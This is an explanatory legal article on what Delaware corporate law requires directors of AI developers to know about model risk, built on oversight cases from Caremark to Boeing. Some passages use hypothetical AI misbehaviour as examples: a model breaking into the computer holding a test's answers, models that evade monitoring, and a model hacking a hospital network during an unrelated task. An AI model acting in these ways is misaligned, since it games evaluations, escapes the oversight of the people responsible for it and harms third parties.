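# What directors of AI developers are legally obliged to know about model risk

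## Who are the directors of AI developers, and what duties do they owe?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are, for most legal purposes, ordinary business corporations. Each has a board of directors, a small group with final legal responsibility for how the company is run. No single body of law determines what directors must find out about the dangers of their company's models. Corporate law, securities law and a handful of new AI statutes each cover part of the question, and judges and legislators developed the first two with other industries in mind.

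The danger at issue is model risk, meaning the risk that an AI model causes serious harm, either through a dangerous capability or through an alignment failure. A dangerous capability is something the model can do that could cause serious harm if used. A model that could guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through making a biological weapon would have one, even if it did only what its users asked. An alignment failure is a model pursuing ends, or using means, that its developer did not intend and would not approve. Suppose a company sets a model a programming test, and the model breaks into the computer that stores the answers. Nobody misused it, and nobody told it to do that. (Bankers use the phrase "model risk" for the chance that a financial model gives wrong numbers, which is a different matter.)

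### What a board does, and what it sees

Delaware law is the usual starting point because so many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. In a June 2026 article on boards and AI, the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson puts the share at roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Some AI developers are incorporated in other states. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* provides that the business of every Delaware corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors".

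At a large company, management (the chief executive, the other officers and the staff below them) does nearly all the work "under the direction of" the board. The directors hire and fire the executive officers, approve long-term plans and the largest transactions, and oversee management. The chief executive often sits on the board too, but many directors have jobs elsewhere and meet only a few times a year.

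Directors know mostly what managers tell them. At an AI developer, researchers test a new model and write up the results, their superiors condense the write-up, and an executive decides how much of it goes into the board's papers. A finding that alarmed the researchers may appear there as one line on a slide. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code nonetheless fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. It does not protect a director who relies on a report knowing that it is wrong.

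Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, a director may also examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the position, and a company that objects has to prove that the purpose is improper. Legally, an AI developer can keep little from a director who asks. Knowing what to ask for is harder, since a director who has never heard of a particular test will not request its results. *AI in the Boardroom*, by the lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso, suggests that AI tools could shift this balance of information between boards and management and make oversight more independent. That may hold at a bank or a retailer, but at an AI developer the tool would quite possibly be one of the company's own models, and so a poor source of independent information about that model.

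### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe two fiduciary duties, the kind that the law imposes on people who look after property or interests belonging to others.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before making a decision and then to act prudently. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language account, explains that directors need to read only what is material to the decision before them, but should "not accept it blindly". Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they reviewed and whether they took expert advice. The standard is gross negligence, so courts intervene only when directors have fallen drastically short of what a careful person in their position would do.

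The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit and to keep their own interests out of their decisions. It prohibits self-dealing, and it also prohibits a director from causing the company to break the law for profit. According to the State of Delaware, directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for complying with the laws that regulate it and that senior managers follow them. The oversight duty grew out of these obligations about legal compliance. It requires directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to heed the information it produces.

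The business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour, applies to both duties. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, and the board acted with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. For example, a board might hear a full briefing on what a new model can do, debate it for an afternoon and vote to release it. If the release then goes wrong, a judge who would have voted against it still has no ground to hold the directors liable for that choice. The rule does not protect a board that never discussed the model, because that board made no decision. The question is then whether the directors failed in oversight.

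Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company put a clause in its charter (its founding document) that frees directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. The clause cannot excuse a breach of loyalty, conduct that is not in good faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. According to Meson, Delaware corporations routinely adopt such clauses. Directors who skim a safety report and approve a dangerous model may well have breached their duty of care, but if their company has such a clause, they will owe no damages for that breach. Anyone seeking damages from them has to prove disloyalty or bad faith, which means knowing disregard of a duty and is much harder to prove than carelessness.

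A charter clause can protect officers as well as directors, but it can't protect officers against claims brought by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf. In those suits, a chief executive who was grossly careless about a model has less protection than an outside director who was equally careless.

Delaware defends this leniency on the ground that rational shareholders would not want directors to fear a lawsuit every time a risk taken in good faith turns out badly. That reasoning is sensible for most business decisions, because shareholders take the losses as well as the gains. It fits model risk less well, because most of the people harmed by a biological weapon made with a model's help would own no shares in the company that built the model and would never have agreed to the risk.

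### How shareholders enforce these duties

When directors breach their duties and harm the company, the claim against them belongs to the company. The board controls the company's claims, and boards seldom vote to sue their own members.

A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. Because the suit takes a decision away from the board, the shareholder must first either ask the board to sue (called making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. Futility is hard to establish because the complaint must set out specific facts that raise a reasonable doubt about whether a majority of the current directors could judge the request independently and without a personal stake. A case note, *Chancery dismisses derivative action based on plaintiffs failure to allege particularized facts* (2024),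 describes a suit that was dismissed at this stage because the shareholder had not pleaded such facts about enough of the directors.

A shareholder can show that a demand would be futile by showing that most of the directors would probably be liable themselves, since directors in that position can hardly weigh the claim fairly. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a Facebook shareholder challenged the board's approval of a share restructuring that would have let Mark Zuckerberg transfer most of his stake and keep voting control. The court affirmed the dismissal, holding that a carelessness claim excused by the charter clause does not make a demand futile, because it does not expose the directors to a substantial likelihood of liability. A shareholder who claims only that the board was careless about model risk will therefore usually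 lose before the court examines what the board did.

Shareholders do not attend board meetings, so their main tool for obtaining specific facts is the books-and-records demand, a formal request under section 220 to inspect company papers. The law firm Akerman (2025) notes that courts often encourage shareholders to use it before they file a derivative suit. The shareholder must have a proper purpose, must describe that purpose and the papers sought with reasonable particularity, and may see only papers specifically related to that purpose.

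Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records on 25 March 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Delaware Law Alert*, 2025). The Delaware Code now lists what a shareholder can ordinarily get, including routine items such as the bylaws and annual accounts, minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board. To obtain other specific records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), most Delaware courts already started with formal board papers and required a reason before ordering companies to produce emails or papers that only officers held. The amendment defined those limits more clearly and raised the burden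 of proof.

Most of the evidence about model risk will therefore come from the board's own file. A shareholder has a fair chance of finding a worrying test result that reached the directors, but will probably never see one that went no further than the head of research. Minutes that show no discussion of model risk may also be useful to the shareholder. Read literally, the list might leave out the slides from a safety briefing after which the board took no action, though it would include the minutes of that meeting.

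### Which developers are listed companies

Delaware's fiduciary duties apply to directors of both private companies and companies listed on a stock exchange. Most securities disclosure rules apply to listed companies, and two important developers joined that group in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on 12 June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*). Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public) and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had declared its registration effective. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated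 public benefit.

OpenAI remains private. In June it disclosed that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), by 1 December the company was still raising private money, had cut its fundraising target after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and expected to list in the first half of 2027.

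| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Public trading began |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Listed | 1986 |
| Alphabet (parent of Google and Google DeepMind) | Listed | 2004 |
| Meta | Listed | 2012 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed | 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed | 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

### Where a duty to know comes from

A duty to know about model risk can come from corporate law, through directors' duties of care and loyalty. It can also come from securities law, because a company cannot accurately describe its material risks to investors without knowing what they are. A third source is AI statutes that require developers to test for certain dangers or report them. In the United States these are mainly state laws, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute when Meson surveyed the field in June 2026.

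Directors owe their corporate-law duties to the company and its shareholders. Securities law and AI statutes mostly bind the company rather than its directors. A listed company owes accurate disclosure to the people who buy, sell or vote its shares, and a developer owes compliance with AI statutes to the government that enforces them for the public. A director's obligation to find out whether the company is complying with these laws comes largely from the duty of loyalty.

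## What does Delaware's oversight duty require a board to know?

The oversight duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of the state's corporate disputes. Shareholders of Caremark International, a health-care company, had sued its directors for breaching their duty of care, and the two sides agreed to settle. Chancellor William Allen had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, not whether the directors had breached their duty, but in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* he also explained what such a claim would require. Directors had to try in good faith to keep themselves informed, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Delaware judges have long called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, as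 Weinstein, Richter and colleagues note in *2024 Caremark Developments*.

### The two-part test

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and turned it into a two-part test. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, quotes the wording that courts still use. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set up such a system and then "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", which kept them from learning of problems that needed their attention.

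The first part applies to a board that never arranged to be told about the danger, and the second to a board that made that arrangement but disregarded the information it received. Most arguments about the second part concern red flags, which are warnings that reach a board and call for a response.

*Stone* also settled that a breach of the oversight duty is a breach of loyalty, so a charter clause cannot protect directors from liability for it. But shareholders must show bad faith under either part of the test.

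### Why carelessness is not enough

In theory, a board does not fail the first part merely because it was busy and never got round to safety. Under *Stone*, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Zurn treats bad faith as worse than gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness, and cites an earlier ruling that directors who were grossly negligent about a corporate disaster are still not liable for it. The court presumes good faith, and the shareholder must rebut that presumption with specific facts.

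Direct evidence of what directors were thinking is rare, so judges infer it from the record. If a danger was obvious and central to the business, and the board's papers show no effort to monitor it, a judge may conclude that the directors knew they were neglecting it, though almost any real effort to monitor it is enough to prevent that conclusion.

Suppose two AI developers release equally dangerous models. One board has a safety committee that meets twice a year and reads a thin summary. The other has never put model safety on its agenda. If the oversight duty covers model risk at all, which is contested, the second board could be liable and the first is probably safe, even though its oversight was poor.

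### Boards without a channel

The modern cases begin with Blue Bell Creameries, which sold only ice cream, according to JD Supra. In early 2015 it had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food, and three people died. The company recalled every product, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, made a books-and-records demand and read the board's minutes. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts Marchand's allegation that the minutes for that year mentioned none of them.

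The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019. The justices called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell and held that Marchand had adequately alleged bad faith because the board had no system of its own for monitoring it (Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* gives the wording). "Mission-critical" is now the standard label for a risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to oversee it rather than leave it entirely to managers. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) reads the opinion as a warning that complete delegation may itself be a failure of oversight.

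Blue Bell, the company in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, was privately held, so the oversight duty also applies to directors of AI developers that are not publicly traded. The court also treated the absence of discussion in the board's minutes as evidence. JD Supra suggests that a court may infer a breach when a board's regular reports contain nothing about a compliance issue critical to the company, particularly where public health and safety are at stake.

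The board of Teligent, a New Jersey maker of generic skin creams and injectable drugs, was somewhat better informed, but its directors still failed to get the main claim against them dismissed. After the company went bankrupt, the administrator who took over its affairs sued the former directors and officers. In a later letter opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) called compliance with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, mission-critical to Teligent. Yet the board never formed an oversight committee or set up a compliance reporting system. In *Chancery Court Lets Bankruptcy Admin Press Suit Against Ex-Pharma D&Os*, Reynolds (2025) reports the administrator's allegation that the directors and officers never looked for a way to inform the board of the FDA's decisions.

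Some bad news still reached the board, including warning letters and inspection findings. The court held in September 2025 that this was not enough, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. If managers decide whether and when to tell the board about compliance, the board does not meet even the minimum. This is probably the most relevant ruling on the first part of the test for AI developers, where an executive may well decide which test results the directors see.

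The same court dismissed the claim that Teligent's directors had ignored red flags. They had seen the FDA's letters, but the administrator's own allegations suggested that nobody had fully explained to them what the letters meant. Under the two parts of the test, the worse a board's information is, the easier it is to show that it had no proper system, but the harder it is to show that it knowingly disregarded a warning.

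Teligent's administrator also had to show less at the start of the case than shareholders usually do. Because the company itself was the plaintiff, the administrator did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile, and the court asked only whether the claims were reasonably conceivable. If an AI developer fails, whoever inherits its claims could sue its directors in the same way.

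### The officers who hold the information

Managers who keep information from a board can be liable too. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have their own oversight duty and declined to dismiss an oversight claim against the company's former head of human resources. Weinstein and colleagues describe this as essentially a duty to report red flags up the chain of command. It applies mainly within the officer's own area, though an especially glaring red flag elsewhere might also trigger it.

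A ruling later in 2023, about the former president of the scooter maker Segway, confirmed that officers, like directors, breach the oversight duty only if they act in bad faith. In the Teligent case, the court let the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer proceed because they were responsible for FDA compliance and had allegedly failed to report known problems. It dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, who was not responsible for FDA compliance. By analogy, a head of research at an AI developer who knowingly kept an alarming test result from the board would be more exposed to liability than the directors who never saw it, though no court has yet ruled on such a case.

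The court ultimately dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' case because the board had tried to repair the company's culture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

### Boards that received warnings

Much of Clovis Oncology's future depended on a lung-cancer drug it was testing. Its shareholders alleged that managers had inflated the drug's success rate by counting patient responses that the trial protocol did not allow, and that the directors saw signs of this and did nothing. In October 2019 the Court of Chancery let the claim go ahead under the second part of the test. The opinion also contains limits that defendants have quoted ever since. The duty "does not demand omniscience", even about mission-critical operations, and shareholders who prove a failure of oversight may still struggle to connect that failure to the company's losses.

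Most boards that received warnings have fared better in court than Clovis's. Weinstein and colleagues describe a run of dismissals in 2023 and early 2024, in which the court discouraged shareholders from bringing oversight suits except in extreme cases. The most instructive dismissal involved the pharmacy chain Walgreens, whose software dispensed insulin pens in boxes of five even when a doctor had prescribed fewer, and insurers paid for the surplus. The board learned of the problem in January 2017, and the company corrected the software fifteen months later. It eventually paid $209.2 million to settle with the government.

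The court dismissed the shareholders' suit. The audit committee had met six times on the matter between April and October 2017 and had heard from the compliance and legal staff each time. The court called a complaint that the board did too little, too late "incompatible with bad faith". It added that knowing of illegality in one part of a vast business does not put directors on notice of a different problem in another.

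How much a board must do depends partly on how serious the risk is. The shoe company Skechers won dismissal of a suit over executives' personal flights on its corporate jets, although its directors had asked management for a policy on such flights and never got one. The court said that some risks are so great that directors must take tangible action, and that inaction alone can then suggest bad faith. When the risk is smaller, even deliberate inaction may not suggest bad faith. If a court applied this reasoning to a credible report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk would rank among the most serious. But the reasoning comes from a trial court's opinion about corporate jets, so it would be rash to rely on it too heavily.

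### Two cases about Boeing

Boeing's shareholders brought oversight suits against its directors over two different safety failures. Judge Morgan Zurn let the first suit proceed past a motion to dismiss in 2021 and ruled against the shareholders in the second in 2026.

| | First case (ruling of 7 September 2021) | Second case (ruling of 13 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people | A door plug blew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024, and eight people had minor injuries |
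| Committee responsible for aircraft safety | None, and no committee's charter mentioned it | An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety in board and committee meetings | The Audit Committee, which handled risk, never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX before the fleet's grounding | The full board discussed it at every meeting |
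| Reporting of incidents to directors | No formal process | Serious incidents due within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Ruling | The claim against the directors could proceed under both parts of the test | Dismissed |

The left-hand column is based on the shareholders' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, described a company that had shifted its focus from engineering towards cost-cutting. The complaint quoted a former director, John Briggs, as saying that the "board doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. One board committee did review risk, but it concentrated on financial risk, and the court would not treat general risk management as oversight of aeroplane safety.

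The shareholders could use both parts of the test, despite the tension between them, because the facts fell into two periods. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the board allegedly had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, and allegedly ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. Even without a reporting system, a board would learn that one of the company's new aircraft had crashed and killed everyone aboard.

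The case settled for a $237.5 million payment to the company and a set of reforms. Boeing created the Aerospace Safety Committee, set up an internal safety organisation that reported to the committee, and promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise. After the door plug blew off, the directors relied on those reforms in their defence.

The immediate cause of the 2024 accident was four missing bolts. Workers had removed them to repair faulty rivets and had not put them back, and nobody had inspected the job or recorded the removal. Federal aviation regulators later listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and accident investigators wrote of "systemic nonconformance issues". The shareholders argued that the directors must have known about these problems. They devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the reports that the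 board had received over three years.

That evidence helped the defendants. Zurn wrote that the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A red flag has to make the need for action so obvious that directors who ignore it must be knowingly neglecting their duty, and the reports did not meet that standard. Many described ordinary manufacturing problems, such as inexperienced workers and late parts, rather than breaches of law. Others concerned objects left in aircraft or retaliation against inspectors, with no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts.

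The court's treatment of two other sets of reports is harder to accept. The first concerned the records workers must keep when they remove a part, which were missing in the door-plug repair. Annual compliance reports told the Audit Committee that the aviation regulator had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about, so the court found no red flag. On that reasoning, a director who reads that a regulator has opened formal proceedings may be legally safer not asking why. The Teligent ruling has a similar effect on red-flag claims, although the directors in that case could still be liable under the first part of the test because there was no proper system.

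The second concerned "stamping", or certifying that a manufacturing step is complete. The directors knew that workers were doing it incorrectly. They learned from the 2023 report that the rate of noncompliance had held steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn nonetheless found that managers were "iteratively addressing" the risk with root-cause analysis, training and new software, and that nothing in the reports called for the board to step in. By the same logic, an AI developer's board could remain within the law if it heard every year that the company's models sometimes evade monitoring and that managers were trying new remedies, even if the problem never improved.

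The shareholders also tried a rarer theory, that the board had set production targets it knew the company could not meet lawfully. They modeled it on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine-safety laws deliberately to save money. Directors who knowingly make a company break the law for profit act in bad faith, however good their reporting system. But Boeing had repeatedly delayed its targets when problems arose, and the shareholders did not allege that the targets were illegal. Courts would probably give an AI developer's board similar deference over a tight release schedule, unless the board knew that meeting the schedule required breaking a law.

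The two rulings differ mostly because their facts differ. A board with no safety committee and a board whose safety committee met about nine times a year would get opposite results under the *Stone* test in any period. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, instead read the second ruling as narrowing the duty. That ruling does show how exacting Delaware courts are about red flags. As Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarises it, a warning has to point clearly to illegality or impending damage, the directors have to consciously ignore it, and it has to bear closely on the harm that follows.

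### What the shareholders' victories decided

In the cases here that favoured shareholders (*Marchand*, *Clovis*, the first Boeing case and the Teligent case), the court refused to dismiss a claim but did not find anyone liable. At that stage, a judge takes the complaint's well-pleaded facts as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and the directors have not yet testified.

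The court in *Marchand* determined that Marchand's allegations, if true, would support a finding that the board failed to implement reasonable oversight. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, though written by specialists, states that the court "determined the board failed" to do so. Boeing's directors made the same distinction about their own case in the 2021 *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, stressing that the court had ruled early and on a partial record. They said they were confident of the outcome once the court had the rest.

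They never tested that confidence, because they settled, as defendants in these cases often do. The drug distributor Cencora paid $111 million to end a suit over suspicious opioid shipments. Meta's directors and officers went to trial on 16 July 2025. Shareholders were claiming $8 billion over the company's handling of users' data and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, thinks it was perhaps the first oversight trial in Delaware's history to involve a director of a listed company. The parties settled before judgment for $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law, or about 2.4% of the sum claimed.

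The Blue Bell case reached trial in February 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food-safety inspection reports, and described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Another executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). The second account is damning about management but does not settle what the directors knew, which is the question in an oversight claim against them.

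The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although days of their testimony about how the company reported and monitored red flags had "raised the court's eyebrows". The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Its post-trial ruling should show what evidence proves bad faith, which pleading-stage rulings cannot do. Until then, directors have more reason to fear the cost of defending and settling a suit than a judgment against them.

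### What the duty asks of a board

The duty requires a board to arrange for information about its mission-critical risks to reach it, to review that information regularly, and to respond when it contains a clear warning. As the Teligent ruling shows, this reporting can't be left to managers' discretion. No ruling fixes a number of meetings or a form of report. *Marchand* leaves directors "great discretion to design context- and industry-specific approaches", so an AI developer's board could use a safety committee, a standing report from the head of safety to the full board, or another arrangement that provides the same information.

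The law firm MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to name someone responsible for AI risks, to take regular and often quarterly reports, and to record in the minutes that directors asked questions and gave instructions. The advice concerns companies that use AI more than companies that build it. It states that the courts' expectations "apply to AI risk", but this is a prediction, since as of May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI. Every company in the leading product-safety cases operated under detailed regulation, and it is disputed how far the duty extends to dangers that no law addresses.

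Directors do not have to understand the technology as well as its engineers do. Boeing's promise to appoint directors with relevant expertise was part of a settlement, and no ruling here makes such expertise a general requirement. A director of an AI developer does not have to be able to check an evaluation of a model's biological knowledge, and may rely in good faith on the people who ran it. But the director does need some way of hearing about a worrying result, and enough explanation to recognise it as worrying.

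Directors also don't have to be right. Delaware law requires "neither omniscience nor infallibility" (Wachtell Lipton, 2026), and courts presume that a board chose its response to a red flag loyally and in good faith. If a board hears that a new model can guide a novice through most of the steps to making a biological weapon, it could delay the release, pay for outside tests, restrict who may use the model, or conclude after a serious discussion that the safeguards are adequate and release it. If that last judgment proved disastrously wrong, the directors would probably still have a good defence to an oversight claim. They would be at much greater risk of liability if the minutes showed that they had heard the finding and moved on without discussing it.

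## Does the oversight duty cover a danger that breaks no law?

Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent all operated under detailed safety regulation, so a board that neglected safety also neglected legal compliance. Much model risk is not regulated this way. A developer that trains, tests and sells a model capable of breaking into computer networks may violate no statute, unless one of the new AI statutes applies.

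Delaware judges distinguish breaches of positive law (binding statutes and regulations) from business risk, which is a danger to the company that breaks no law and that directors may weigh and accept. The Delaware courts have not settled whether the oversight duty covers business risk at all, and this is the central legal dispute about directors and model risk.

### Citigroup and the problem of hindsight

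In the leading case on business risk, shareholders sued the directors of the bank Citigroup for failing to monitor its exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. That exposure was allegedly $55 billion by late 2007. House prices fell, borrowers defaulted, and in January 2008 the bank announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Most of the directors had served on the audit and risk committee, and the shareholders alleged that they had ignored red flags going back to 2005. These were generally public news, such as a column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcy of a subprime lender and the downgrading of mortgage bonds.

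Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). He saw it as an attempt by shareholders to hold directors liable for business decisions that had turned out badly. Companies earn returns by taking risks, and after a huge loss a judge can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the odds or judged them correctly and were unlucky. Hindsight bias makes this harder, because people who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

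Legal compliance is less of a problem, since directors have no discretion to break the law. A judge can ask whether Blue Bell's board monitored food safety without deciding how much listeria was worth tolerating for profit.

Chandler wrote that a shareholder might succeed in a claim about business risk "under some set of facts", and he gave as an example of bad faith a director who consciously disregards an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. Gentile and Christensen (2009), lawyers at a firm that represented Citigroup in the case, read the decision as the first acknowledgement that a duty to oversee business risk exists. They also thought it made such a claim even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim. Several later judges, however, have described the existence of the duty as an open question.

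### Two hacked companies

The hotel company Marriott bought its rival Starwood for $13 billion in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's guest reservation system since July 2014, and Marriott did not detect them until September 2018. The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

Marriott's directors knew a good deal about the general danger. They had ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016, but they did not order a specific check of Starwood's cybersecurity before Marriott bought it. In February 2017 the chief information officer told them that Starwood's standards did not require certain kinds of encryption or compliance with the payment card industry's security rules, and that Marriott would work on these weaknesses. They heard more in 2018, including a plan to finish moving Starwood onto Marriott's technology standards by September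 2019. When the chief executive learned in September 2018 that investigators had found malicious software, he told the board the next day.

In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Judge Lori Will (2021) dismissed the shareholders' suit. The shareholders had waited too long to sue over the checks that were not made before the purchase. After the purchase, the board clearly had a reporting system, and the shareholders offered no specific facts showing that the directors knowingly let Marriott violate the law. Hogan Lovells' *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* describes the court as finding a "flawed effort" to deal with the risk, which is not a deliberate failure to act.

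Marriott may have broken some laws. A federal court in Maryland had already let customers pursue claims that the company violated state notification statutes by taking too long to tell them about the breach. This didn't help the shareholders, because they hadn't alleged facts suggesting that the directors delayed in bad faith.

The board of SolarWinds knew much less than Marriott's. SolarWinds sold Orion, network management software that needed access to customers' systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and the company said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. After SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

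According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. Of the two committees responsible for the subject, one heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned another discussion that never took place. The shareholders alleged that the other committee never discussed it, but minutes that the company produced late recorded a discussion in April 2020. Nobody told the directors that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, when an outsider warned the technical staff about it.

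In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock called cybersecurity mission-critical for online service providers but dismissed the shareholders' suit. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that the company broke the law, the board had at least a minimal reporting system, and no red flag serious enough to imply bad faith had reached the directors. The shareholders cited cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the New York Stock Exchange, but Glasscock said neither document was positive law on how a company must manage cyber risks. He thought the board committees' long silence looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, but he would not infer bad faith from it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision on 17 May 2023 for the reasons he gave, SC Media (2023)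 reported.

Glasscock also raised two questions he did not need to answer. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, though he could envision an "extreme hypothetical" in which one would. And he doubted whether a board's poor oversight is closely enough connected to a company's losses when outside criminals cause the harm.

### The case for covering model risk

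A shareholder suing over model risk would begin with *Marchand*, which treated food safety as mission-critical for Blue Bell, a company that sold only ice cream. A company that sells little except access to its AI models is in a similar position, and a model that helped to kill many people could well destroy the company's business even if nobody had broken a law. *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity* (Arlen, 2025) similarly argues that Blue Bell's customers could be expected to avoid ice cream recently found to contain listeria even if selling it had been legal.

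Chandler's worry about hindsight also has less force against a board that never sought test results. A judge who condemns a release that directors approved after reading the results is second-guessing their decision, but if they never arranged to see any, the judge only has to decide whether they tried to find out. Chandler's example of bad faith, a conscious refusal to stay informed about the company's risks, seems to cover a board that deliberately avoids learning what its models can do.

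*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, goes further and suggests that an AI application could be Glasscock's "extreme hypothetical", given how extreme some of the risks are. This probably misreads him. He used the phrase in a sentence about "bad faith actions of directors", so he more likely meant extreme conduct than extreme danger. On his account, even a catastrophic risk would not be enough unless the directors did something like order the research staff to stop sending them test results.

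Glasscock's doubt about outside criminals applies to only part of model risk. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer can argue, as SolarWinds could, that somebody else committed the crime. The comparison is imperfect, because SolarWinds was a victim of the hackers, whereas the developer would have supplied the tool. The developer cannot make this argument about an alignment failure, such as its model breaking into a hospital's network during a task unrelated to hospitals, because there is no outside criminal to blame.

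### The case against

AI developers are in the business of releasing powerful models, and almost any release carries some danger. A more capable model can usually earn more money and do more damage. Where no statute sets a limit, a judge would have to decide how much danger was too much, a kind of question Chandler thought courts answer badly. Shareholders could also use a broad duty to get around charter clauses that protect directors from damages, by describing a careless release as a failure of oversight.

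Arlen, a law professor at New York University, identifies a further problem that is harder to answer. Shareholders must show that proper oversight would have prevented the company's loss. If the danger is a breach of law, they need only show that the directors would have discovered it, because directors must stop any breach they discover. But directors may decide to go ahead despite a lawful danger, so even a board that kept itself ignorant in bad faith could argue that a well-informed board might have released the same model.

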